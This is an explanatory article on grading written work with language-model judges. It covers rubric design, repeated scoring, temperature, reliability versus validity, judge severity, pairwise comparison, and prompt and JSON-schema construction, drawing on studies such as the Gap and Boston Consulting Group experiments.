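# Grading written work with a language model: rubrics, repeated scoring and checks of agreement

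## How a language model grades a document

To grade a document with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a person gives it the document and a written standard and asks for scores. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap in which pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received each plan with instructions on what to look for and returned four scores: 0 to 6 for the opportunities the plan identified, 0 to 6 for the risks, 1 to 5 for the quality of the action steps and 1 to 5 for strategic insight. A plan with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 3 would total 15 out of a possible 22.

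A rubric is the written standard for grading. It consists of criteria, which are scored separately, and level descriptions, which describe what work at a given score looks like. In the Gap rubric, a 5 for strategic insight required a non-obvious insight with its downstream effects, and a 1 meant no strategic thinking. The judge is the language model that applies the rubric, while "rater" here always means a human. The judge grades a work product, which is a finished document made for a purpose, such as a memo, plan, report or essay. A work product may come from people, an AI system, or both together, as at Gap, where everyone had Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

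Researchers seldom stop at one set of four numbers. The whole procedure usually runs like this:

1. Researchers write the rubric.
2. A program sends the judge the rubric and the document and asks for the scores as JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields that other software can read directly.
3. The program repeats the request. One complete grading of one document by one judge is a run, and Farach and colleagues used three runs per document.
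4. The program takes the median, which with three runs is the middle score.
5. A second judge, a different model, grades some of the same documents. At Gap this was the larger GPT-4o, on 176 of them.
6. Trained human raters grade a sample with the same rubric, without seeing the model's scores.

Repeating the request and taking the median reduces the effect of chance on one model's scores. Using a second model as a judge can expose a quirk of the first, provided the two do not share it. Only human raters provide a reading of the documents that does not come from a language model, so a study that stops at the median shows that its judge is consistent but shows very little about whether the scores are right.

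### Why two runs can differ

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a raw number for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities. The software around the model then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread, with lower temperatures favouring the most likely token. If the raw number for token *i* is *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

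Suppose the judge is about to write the score for strategic insight, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 60% for a 3, 35% for a 4 and 5% for a 2. Two runs will then give the same score a little less than half the time. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 74%, 25% and 0.5%, and two runs match about 61% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should be identical. But small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and one changed word early in an answer can affect everything written after it. Farach and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but only 53% of the plans got the same score in all three runs.

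Lowering the temperature gives the judge no new information about the document. In the example, the 35% probability of a score of 4 indicates that the plan is borderline, but at temperature 0 the score no longer reflects this.

### Steady and wrong

Testing theory distinguishes reliability, which is how closely scores agree when the grading is repeated, from validity, which is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

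A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy gives a consistent result, and averaging repeated readings doesn't remove the error. The scale will still rank a family correctly by weight, but it can keep a boxer out of a weight class. Nagl (2026) makes the same point about marks in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, a survey of the evidence on grading law exams by hand and by machine. A judge's grades can correlate perfectly with the examiner's even when every one is three points too high, which doesn't affect a ranking but can change who passes.

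Severity is a grader's general tendency to score lower than other graders, and leniency is the tendency to score higher. Language models can differ greatly in severity. *Agent4Spec* (2026) reports an evaluation in which several models compared a software interface with rival products and listed the functions it lacked. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, the four leading models all scored above 4.70. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, no model scored above 2.10. Human evaluators scored the same four models between 4.36 and 4.74. Anyone who saw only the Claude scores would conclude that the work was poor, and repeating the scoring with the same judge would probably not change that conclusion.

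If a grader is consistently too severe, we can measure its error on work whose correct score is known and adjust every score by that amount. This doesn't work for a grader that measures the wrong thing. Christodoulou and Wheadon, in *The black box of AI assessment*, give the extreme case of an AI grader that measures only the length of an essay. Its scores would be highly reproducible but would be a poor measure of writing quality. Their milder case is a ten-word spelling test, on which any two markers will agree, though it covers only a small part of writing well. Length is a realistic worry for model grading because longer documents are often better, so a model that grades by length can seem valid for quite a while.

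### Scoring, comparing and checking

The Gap judge rated one plan at a time on a scale. Researchers also use language models to pick the better of two documents and to check an answer against a prepared reference. All three are called grading, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Checking a reply against a reference answer suits questions that have a right answer. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which GPT-5-mini graded participants' replies to an open-ended follow-up question. The model received a benchmark correct answer, along with descriptions and short examples of fully correct, partially correct and incorrect replies. The prompt instructed it to be extremely rigorous and to infer nothing that the participant had not written. With such a reference, the judge does not have to know the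 answer. Nagl notes that without one, judges agree with experts only on questions the judges can answer themselves. But a single reference gives only one line of reasoning. On BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions, results that people had reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's were among the main points of disagreement between the judge and the human graders.

An action plan for a supply-chain department has no reference answer, and two good plans may have hardly a sentence in common. There is a strong case for comparing such documents in pairs instead of grading each one alone. A judge's severity then matters much less, because a harsh judge marks both documents down and may still choose the right winner. Choosing the better of two documents also seems easier than judging how good one is. The best evidence for this in Nagl's survey comes from JudgmentBench,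 in which practising attorneys graded answers that were deliberately written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. The attorneys' ordering correlated with the intended one at 0.91 (1 is the same order and 0 is no relation) when they compared answers in pairs, and at 0.15 when they scored them with a rubric. GPT-5.4's orderings agreed only loosely with the attorneys' under either method, at 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with the rubric.

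That gap probably overstates the advantage for ordinary documents. The JudgmentBench answers were better or worse in every respect because prompting had produced their quality levels. A real plan may be strong on risks but vague about who does what by when. On 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals, Cope and colleagues found that comparing pairs of scripts using the professor's rubric worked no better than scoring each script against it.

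The larger difficulty with comparison is that it only ranks documents within one set. The best of a set of bad plans still ranks first, and the result shifts when the set changes. The ranking doesn't show whether a plan is good enough to use or which part of it is weak. An experimenter who wants to know how much a training course improved people's memos, and whether the gain was in analysis or presentation, needs a score for each criterion on a fixed scale. So does a teacher who owes a student reasons for a grade. Comparison also takes extra work. The 164 plans in the Gap study make 13,366 possible pairs, and although nobody needs to judge them all, somebody has to choose which pairs to judge and fit a statistical model to the results. For these reasons, most grading of work products scores one document at a time, although this introduces the problem of severity.

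### From word overlap to model judges

Before language models could do this work, automatic grading mostly meant counting the words and short phrases a text shared with a reference text. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, both work this way. They take little computation and give the same score every time, but a good answer scores lower if it uses different words, and the score comes with no reason. On legal summaries, Nagl reports, experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21. In a separate comparison of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

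Two 2023 papers established the approach that replaced these measures. *G-Eval*, by Yang Liu and colleagues, had a language model write out evaluation steps and then fill in a scoring form. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, gave the method its usual name and used GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions. Zheng and colleagues also found that model judges tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. Farach and colleagues cite that paper as the model for their own grading, but a department's action plan differs enough from a chatbot's reply to a test question that the newer use needs separate evidence.

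Researchers running experiments on workers adopted the method almost at once. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), published in September 2023, describes an experiment that spring in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did realistic consulting tasks with or without GPT-4. About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by answering 18 questions. Two human graders, who were consultants or business-school students, scored each answer, and the average of their scores was the main measure of quality. GPT-4 then scored the same answers separately, as a robustness check.

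Access to GPT-4 raised both the human grades and GPT-4's grades, but by different amounts. Human graders scored consultants who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it 1.75 points above the control group's average of 4.1, a gain of 42.5%. GPT-4 scored them 1.34 points above the control group, a gain of only 18.6%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute part of this difference to GPT-4 being "a more lenient grader" that gave the control group higher scores. The percentages imply that GPT-4's average for the control group was about 7.2. If that average had been 4.1, the 1.34-point gain would have been 33%, so leniency accounts for more than half of the gap between the two percentages. GPT-4 was more lenient even though its prompt had cast it as a harsh grader who was not afraid to give low scores.

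The other consultants in the study had to tell a fictional chief executive which of three brands to invest in, a question with a correct answer. The control group chose the right brand about 84.5% of the time, while the two groups with GPT-4 did so only 60% and 70% of the time. Yet human graders who scored the quality of the written recommendations on a 1–10 scale gave the GPT-4 groups marks 18% and 25% higher than the control group's, and the advantage held even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand. GPT-4 and the human evaluators agreed on whether an answer was correct in more than 95% of cases. Even agreement that high on a question with a known answer doesn't show how well a grader will judge the quality of a memo. A rubric that asks about clarity and reasoning will also reward a clear, well-reasoned recommendation of the wrong brand, whether a person or a model applies it.

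### Where model grading is used now

In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, the main result came from human grades, and the model's grades supported it. In the later Gap experiment, the model's median score was the main outcome, and human raters checked a sample. Cost explains much of the change, since a program can regrade several hundred documents in an afternoon for very little money.

Benchmarks of AI-written documents rely even more heavily on model judges, because AI systems produce work faster than experts can read it. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) used model judges from three companies, each of which gave 75 research papers by five automated systems an overall score from 1 to 5. Nagl finds that the leading legal benchmarks have settled on one design since 2025, in which an expert writes a separate rubric for each task and a language model checks the answer against it.

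Human checks of a model's grading are often narrower than they look. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), a rubric judge scored AI agents' attempts to reproduce published research from 0 to 1. Eleven people then compared attempts by an agent called Faraday with attempts by two rivals, and ranked Faraday first in 71% of 41 rankings, where guessing would give 33%. But the researchers state that they picked only tasks on which the judge had already placed Faraday at least 0.2 ahead. The result therefore supports the judge on clear cases but doesn't show whether it is reliable on close ones.

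Schools also use language models for grading, sometimes by having them compare essays. At Christodoulou and Wheadon's company, No More Marking, AI judges make 90% of the comparisons between pupils' essays and teachers make the other 10%, which is enough for people to see every piece of writing twice. They report that two humans agree on which essay is better about 85% of the time, and that the AI judges agree with humans 82–83% of the time.

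The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and imposes duties on their makers and users from December 2027. Nagl concludes from the evidence that a rubric judge is ready to give students feedback and to score benchmarks, but that where credit is at stake it can assist an examiner, not replace one. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, states in *Principles of AI use in marking* that letting AI alone determine a student's mark does not comply with its requirements.

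## The rubric: criteria, levels and points

With a holistic rubric, the grader gives the whole document one score, while with an analytic rubric, the grader scores several criteria separately. The Gap rubric was analytic, so a reader could see that a plan was strong on opportunities and weak on action steps, which would not have been visible from a single score out of 22.

Criteria also differ in form. "Names a person responsible for each step" is a yes/no criterion. "Quality of the action steps, 1 to 5" is a graded criterion, with ordered levels and ideally a description of each. A rubric can be general or specific to one task. "The argument is clear" suits almost any memo, while "mentions that vitamin C is not an approved cancer treatment" suits replies to one medical question.

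### Evidence on each kind

The evidence is strongest for rubrics written for the task. In an experiment Nagl reports, GPT-5 graded German law exams with and without the sample solution and the examiner's grading scheme. Providing both raised its weighted kappa with the human graders from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law. Weighted kappa measures agreement corrected for chance and penalises larger gaps more. The public-law figure comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5.1, a later model. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, also found that model judges were better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones with human-written rubrics for the particular question than with coarser rubrics or none.

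Graders agree more often on yes/no criteria, though the yes/no format may not always be the reason. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had an open model grade short science answers as correct or incorrect, and then with five labels. With five labels, its accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. But the labels included categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they weren't simply a finer scale. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38–58% of the time on four graded criteria such as helpfulness, where it was within one level 85–93% of the time. Factual accuracy may just have been easier to judge than the other four.

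Nagl points out that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. Two graders who would give a plan 3 and 5 can agree that it passes. Yes/no criteria don't guarantee agreement either. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) used criteria written by cancer doctors to grade AI replies to 282 questions from a US pancreatic cancer helpline. Two of these doctors independently graded replies to 40 questions on 424 criteria, nearly all of them yes/no, and their kappa was only 0.518.

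Splitting an overall score into parts does not reliably improve a model's agreement with human graders. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared holistic and analytic rubrics on student essays. For one essay question, the model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.437 under a holistic rubric and at 0.388 to 0.464 under various analytic ones. For another, the correlation was 0.695 under the holistic rubric and 0.595 to 0.696 under the analytic ones. The holistic instructions for the first question involved several complicated decisions, so there was more to gain from separating them. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found weighted kappas of about 0.6 on overall essay scores, but agreement varied across separate traits. The models were consistently harsher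 than humans on grammar and conventions.

An analytic rubric is therefore worth having mainly when somebody needs the separate scores. It may not make the total any more accurate.

### Points, weights and penalties

The usual formula for the total is:

score = 100 × (points earned − penalty points) ÷ points available

"Points available" counts only the criteria that can earn points. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the formula without penalties in *PLawBench*, a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, while Zhao and colleagues include penalties. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sets negative totals to zero.

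The weights can matter more than the list of criteria. One PanCanBench question, with a 44-point rubric, asks whether there are studies of high-dose vitamin C alongside chemotherapy. Mentioning recent trials earns 5 points, identifying them with citations earns 5, and four details of the trials earn 1 each. Advising the patient to consult an oncologist earns 10, stating that treatment guidelines don't recommend vitamin C earns 10, and noting that it lacks regulatory approval earns 5. A reply with only the advice and the two warnings scores 25 out of 44, or 57%, without naming a study. A reply that only describes the trials, but does so fully, scores 14, or 32%. That may be the right priority for patient safety, but the score would mislead someone who took it as a measure of how well the reply answered the question.

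Penalties work the same way. The rubric for a question about confirming that cancer has spread to the liver has 45 points and two penalties of 5. A reply that earns 35 points scores 78%. If it also wrongly states that a scan alone can confirm the spread, its score falls to 67%. The mistake lowers the score by 11 percentage points, as much as leaving out a 5-point fact would.

Graded criteria also carry weights, even when nobody has chosen them. At Gap, two plans could differ by at most 20 points, and 12 of those came from the longer scales for opportunities and risks. The worst possible plan would still score 2 out of 22, because the other two scales started at 1.

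### Making "strategic insight" checkable

Suppose a grader has to score a one-page plan for strategic insight from 1 to 5, with only the Gap rubric's brief descriptions of a 5 (a non-obvious insight and its effects) and a 1 to go on. Here are two invented paragraphs from a clothing company's supply-chain department. The weak one reads:

> AI will help our department work smarter and stay ahead of the competition. Copilot will save the team hours on reports and emails, which frees us to focus on strategic priorities and deliver more value to customers.

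The strong one reads:

> Our planners revise store orders once a week because writing up the forecast takes two days. Copilot could cut that to two hours and allow daily revisions. But our factories book fabric four weeks ahead and can't act on daily changes. We should negotiate shorter booking times first and give Copilot to the planners afterwards.

The table replaces the scale with four yes/no criteria and one penalty, and shows how a fairly strict grader might score both paragraphs.

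| Criterion | Points | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an effect of AI beyond saving time or money on the task itself | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains the effect with a specific fact about the department | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Traces the effect to another team, a supplier or customers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Changes the plan because of the effect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Promises a benefit without explaining how it would come about | −2 | −2 | 0 |
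| **Total out of 10, with a minimum of 0** | | **0** | **10** |
| **Original scale, 1 to 5** | | **1** | **5** |

Two careful graders using the original scale could still disagree. One might give the weak paragraph a 2 because it at least mentions priorities and competitors. Another, who has worked in supply chains, might give the strong paragraph a 4 because everyone in the trade knows about fabric bookings.

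With the checklist, a lenient grader might accept "frees us to focus on strategic priorities" as an effect beyond saving time, which would raise the weak paragraph to 1 out of 10. A strict grader might take 2 points off the strong paragraph because it presents the factories as an obstacle without describing how daily revisions would affect them. But these graders can see exactly which criterion they disagree on and reword it. Two people who gave a 4 and a 5 for "insight" would know much less about why their scores differ.

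The checklist also no longer tests whether the insight is non-obvious, because that depends on what the reader already knows.

### RAND's comparison of five graders

Since a checklist takes work to build, it matters whether the extra structure makes a judge more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of building a grader:

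- The single-rubric method gives the judge the whole rubric in one request.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method checks each required item in its own request and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model break the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to revise the instructions repeatedly until the error on practice examples falls.

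The researchers tried these methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded material: 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 long biology answers, and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. They measured the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale. An error of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 6 means that the judge was 0.6 points off on average. These are the errors for GPT-4.1:

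| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or close to best everywhere, and the elaborate methods sometimes failed badly. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimised prompts fitted the model-written practice examples too closely. The subcriteria weights also came from such examples.

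The report's headline figure, that the single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points, mostly shows the benefit of a better model, because the comparison is with weaker models that also used a single rubric. The table is better evidence about method. Some smaller models were exceptions. On the biology answers, some of which had as many as 22 required items, checking items one at a time cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

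The experiment also does not show that criteria are useless. The single rubric for the biology answers already contained the experts' lists of required content. Dev and colleagues tested whether a model could improve a rubric by rewriting or rearranging it, and found that it mostly could not. The essay experts had also given a single holistic score, which may have favoured a judge that did the same.

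### What happens without the official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, examined the rubric part by part. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. As checks, Lin added an empty answer sheet, which always scored zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

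With the full rubric, which included the official answer where the exam board had published one, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores and the choice of judge explained 0.2%. Most of the rest came from differences in how judges scored particular answers. Six judges that cost more gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

Lin then had the judges regrade twelve of the questions with parts of the rubric missing. Reliability is measured here as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of score variance that comes from the documents rather than the graders or chance. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping the official answer left reliability nearly unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880 for the full rubric. Removing the official answer as well cut it to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad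 on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions they could only check against the official answer, the spread in scores between answers fell to about a third of its former size.

This is strong evidence for giving a judge the right answer when there is one. It is less useful for grading a memo or a plan, because nearly all the benefit came from the official answer and such documents don't have one. The essays in Lin's experiment are a closer comparison. The six answers to each essay question, three from each model, received scores that differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whether the judge had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No human graded them, so the experiment can't show which.

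### Choosing a scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks and included summaries, chatbot answers and pairs of sentences to rate for similarity. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

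The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, and it didn't hold for every kind of material. Agreement was highest on the 0–100 scale for sentence similarity and on the 0–10 scale for chatbot answers. The kind of material affected agreement far more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity but only 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for chatbot answers, which are closer to the documents people want graded at work.

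The raters could also use fractions, so a 0–5 scale allowed as many different scores as 0–100. The experiment compared ranges of numbers and did not test whether five levels are better than ten. A short scale is still more practical, because someone can write a distinct description for each of five or six levels but not for each of a hundred. Changing scales midway through a study is also risky. On chatbot answers, the same model's scores on different scales agreed at only about 0.74 on average, even after Li and colleagues converted them to a common range.

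### How rubrics fail

Vague wording is the most familiar problem. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of "appropriately recommends urgent care", which is easy to read but leaves the grader to decide what is appropriate. Zhao and colleagues found a similar case by having two models grade the same replies. One criterion, worth 10 points, said that high-dose vitamin C has not been proven to improve outcomes in cancer. One model gave a reply no points because it did not mention this, while the other gave it all 10 because it did not support using vitamin C. The revised criterion required the reply to state this explicitly.

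*ExecRubrics* uses a model to turn written criteria into short computer programs, which give the same verdict every time. These programs often matched or outperformed a judge using the written criteria. But each program fixes one interpretation of a word like "appropriately", and that interpretation may be wrong.

Some criteria reward quantity. If each risk in a plan earns a point, up to six, six one-line risks get full marks and two carefully argued ones get a third of the marks. In PanCanBench, Claude models scored lowest among the commercial systems, mainly because their replies were too brief to cover everything on the doctors' lists. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other GPT models. Asking for the three most important risks would remove part of the incentive to pad. Penalties for wrong statements also help, but only with mistakes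 that the rubric's writer foresaw.

A top level can also be too easy to reach. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a study in which three readers scored six student essays and 24 AI-written ones in Korean on 16 criteria. All 72 ratings of the AI essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for suitable tone. These two criteria could hardly separate the AI essays from each other, but they produced 8.19 points of the 18.35-point gap between the AI and student essays. Anyone who saw only the totals might conclude that the AI essays were much better argued, when nearly half of their lead came from spelling and tone. The Gap experiment also had too many top scores.

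A rubric fails most seriously when it omits what experts care about most. Nagl describes a study of the exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board, in which the examining committee failed three AI-written judgments for fundamental errors and gave them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A model judge that had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. This can happen when a rubric simply adds up points, because a document can earn them for structure, style and citations while getting the central question wrong. Even a 10-point penalty would leave its score high. It might be better to cap the score, for example at 30 for any plan that breaks the law, though nobody has tested whether a cap would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments.

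### Who should write the rubric

Experts write better rubrics than models do, but their time is expensive. According to Nagl, each PLawBench task, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time. Zhao and colleagues needed 3,130 criteria for their 282 questions. Two doctors independently drafted criteria for each question, a model clarified the wording and merged duplicates, and a third doctor decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth.

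They also asked GPT-5 to write rubrics from the same guidelines and sample replies the doctors had received. With the AI-written rubrics, the average score rose by 17.9 points and the best system reached 95.2%, but 18 of the 22 systems moved by one place or less in the ranking. A model's rubric may therefore be good enough for ranking AI systems that differ widely, but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough for patients. Dhole and Agichtein describe model-written rubrics as generic and under-specified. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions improved its rubrics, but they were still worse than the experts'.

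It seems best for an expert and a model to write the rubric together, as long as the expert makes the decisions about substance. A model is useful for finding ambiguous wording, since two judges that read a criterion differently will give different scores. But agreement between models is a poor test of the revised rubric. Nagl cites work by Han and Kim in which clarifying rubrics without human scores made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. The RAND results for metaprompting are another reason not to let a model simply add detail, as is Kucia and colleagues' finding that short keyword prompts generally beat long rubric text when a judge scores several traits.

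Nagl also recommends finalizing the rubric before grading starts. If graders find a defect later, the rubric's author should issue a new version, and the graders should rescore every document on the criteria that changed. Otherwise two equally good documents could get different scores because one was graded before the correction.

### Compliance or quality?

A common objection to checklists is that they measure compliance, not quality. Good work depends on how its parts fit together and on which points the writer chose to leave out, and a list of separate items can miss both. The checklist for strategic insight is open to this objection. A plan might say, "Faster reports will give the finance team more to read, because we send them eleven a week, so we will start with one report." This passage earns 10 out of 10 because it names an effect, explains it with a fact, traces it to another team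 and changes the plan. The paragraph about the factories gets the same score, but few managers would call the passage about reports strategic.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the objection. In this experiment, attorneys recovered the intended order of quality far better by comparing answers in pairs than by scoring them with rubrics. With about 1,500 judgments of each kind, the two methods' correlations with the intended order differed by 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.02), so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, Nagl notes that the attorneys agreed only moderately when they used the rubrics, and that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers beforehand. The result may be partly due to poor rubrics.

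An expert who grades without a rubric still applies a standard, but nobody else can see it. These private standards differ a great deal. When 15 or 16 graders marked the same German law exams with a model solution but no point scheme, the highest and lowest grades for each exam were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. In another study that Nagl reports, the spread was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one. A student or an employee can also challenge a written criterion more easily than an overall impression.

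This reply justifies having a written standard, but it doesn't show that the standard captures quality. Criteria can close some of the gap by describing reasoning, as in "changes the plan because of the effect", instead of only checking whether a topic is mentioned. Nagl also suggests reserving up to a tenth of the points for overall judgment and requiring a written reason for awarding them, a compromise that still needs testing. In the insight example, a grader could then give the factory paragraph one more point than the finance one.

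To test a rubric before using it, experts can rank about a dozen documents by quality without looking at the rubric, then compare their ranking with the rubric's. If a document they ranked near the bottom scores near the top, they can look for the criterion that raised its score or for one that is missing. They should test the revised rubric on new documents, because it is easy to adjust the points until they fit the first dozen.

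## The grading request: instructions, JSON output and adding up the score

A program sends the judge a request containing the finished rubric and everything else the judge needs. How the program assembles the request can change the scores, even if the rubric stays the same.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* describes one such program in full. In the experiment, 1,174 adults in Argentina received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. They read a report containing text, a chart and a table, then wrote a reply that answered three questions about the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an AI assistant. GPT-5-mini graded the replies one at a time, and two economics students later checked a sample.

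### The parts of a request

The request for each reply had six parts:

1. The role told the judge to be strict and to give 0 points for anything the participant hadn't written.
2. The task materials were the boss's email, the report and the participants' instructions.
3. The rubric listed the criteria and the points for each.
4. The scored examples were short sample answers, one or more for each score level.
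5. The document was the participant's reply.
6. The output format was a single JSON object with fixed field names.

Nothing in the request told the judge who had written the reply or whether that person had used AI.

The role probably matters least, since GPT-4 was lenient in the Boston Consulting Group experiment despite its instructions to be harsh. Detailed instructions have a clearer effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Adding detailed instructions and examples rarely changed a judge's accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but it made the judges stricter. The share of errors in which a judge had passed a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points.

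Instructions also have to explain what the numbers mean. In the same study, judges that rated the toxicity of sentences on a scale from −3 to 3 gave higher ratings than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Longer prompts that described each score reduced the problem.

Scored examples help a little. Rao and Callison-Burch added five of them to requests for grading college chemistry answers, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 of the 819 decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. Their software picks examples with a balance of verdicts, because mostly passing examples may bias the model toward passing answers.

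Examples can also correct the judge's scale without improving its ranking. When *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) added scored examples to requests for grading 55 physics essay scripts, the judges' marks moved much closer to the human marks, but their rankings still bore almost no relation to the human ranking. The human markers hardly agreed with each other either (their average rank correlation was 0.054), so there may have been no real order for the judges to find.

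A request to regrade a revised document should leave out the previous score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines systems that regrade after each revision with the previous score still in the request, and concludes that this makes the new score less independent. The request should also mark where the document begins and ends, since the document may contain text aimed at the judge.

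### What a schema guarantees

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must have and the values each field may take. This one covers a single criterion from the Gap rubric, the quality of the action steps:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "action_steps": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "evidence": {"type": "string"},
        "reason": {"type": "string"},
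        "score": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]}
      },
      "required": ["evidence", "reason", "score"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  "required": ["action_steps"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

And this is an answer that fits it:

```json
{
  "action_steps": {
    "evidence": "Ana will test Copilot on the May forecast",
    "reason": "Names a person and a date, but gives only one step.",
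    "score": 3
  }
}
```

The evidence field holds words copied from the plan. A program can search the plan for them and reject the model's answer if they aren't there. This catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, also requires its judge to cite a passage for every verdict. *Alice* (2026), a benchmark of short answers in German, has its judge return the exact name of a rubric level instead of a number, so the judge has to choose one of the written descriptions.

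Asking for this format in the prompt makes it likely but not certain. To enforce it, many systems use constrained decoding. Before the model writes each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

new probability of an allowed token = old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens

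Suppose the judge has reached the score field and gives a probability of 48% to a 4, 32% to a 3 and 20% to a quotation mark, which would start the word "four" and break the schema. The software removes the quotation mark and divides the other two probabilities by 0.8, which gives 60% and 40%, so a 4 is still 1.5 times as likely as a 3. The software doesn't evaluate the plan, so it can't favor the more accurate score.

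Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this procedure can't make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the schema allows that answer, because every step divides the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. A grading schema can easily break the last condition. If a plan is missing its second page, the correct answer may be that it can't be scored, but the schema above forces the judge to pick a number. Rao and Callison-Burch's software therefore lets the judge answer "cannot assess".

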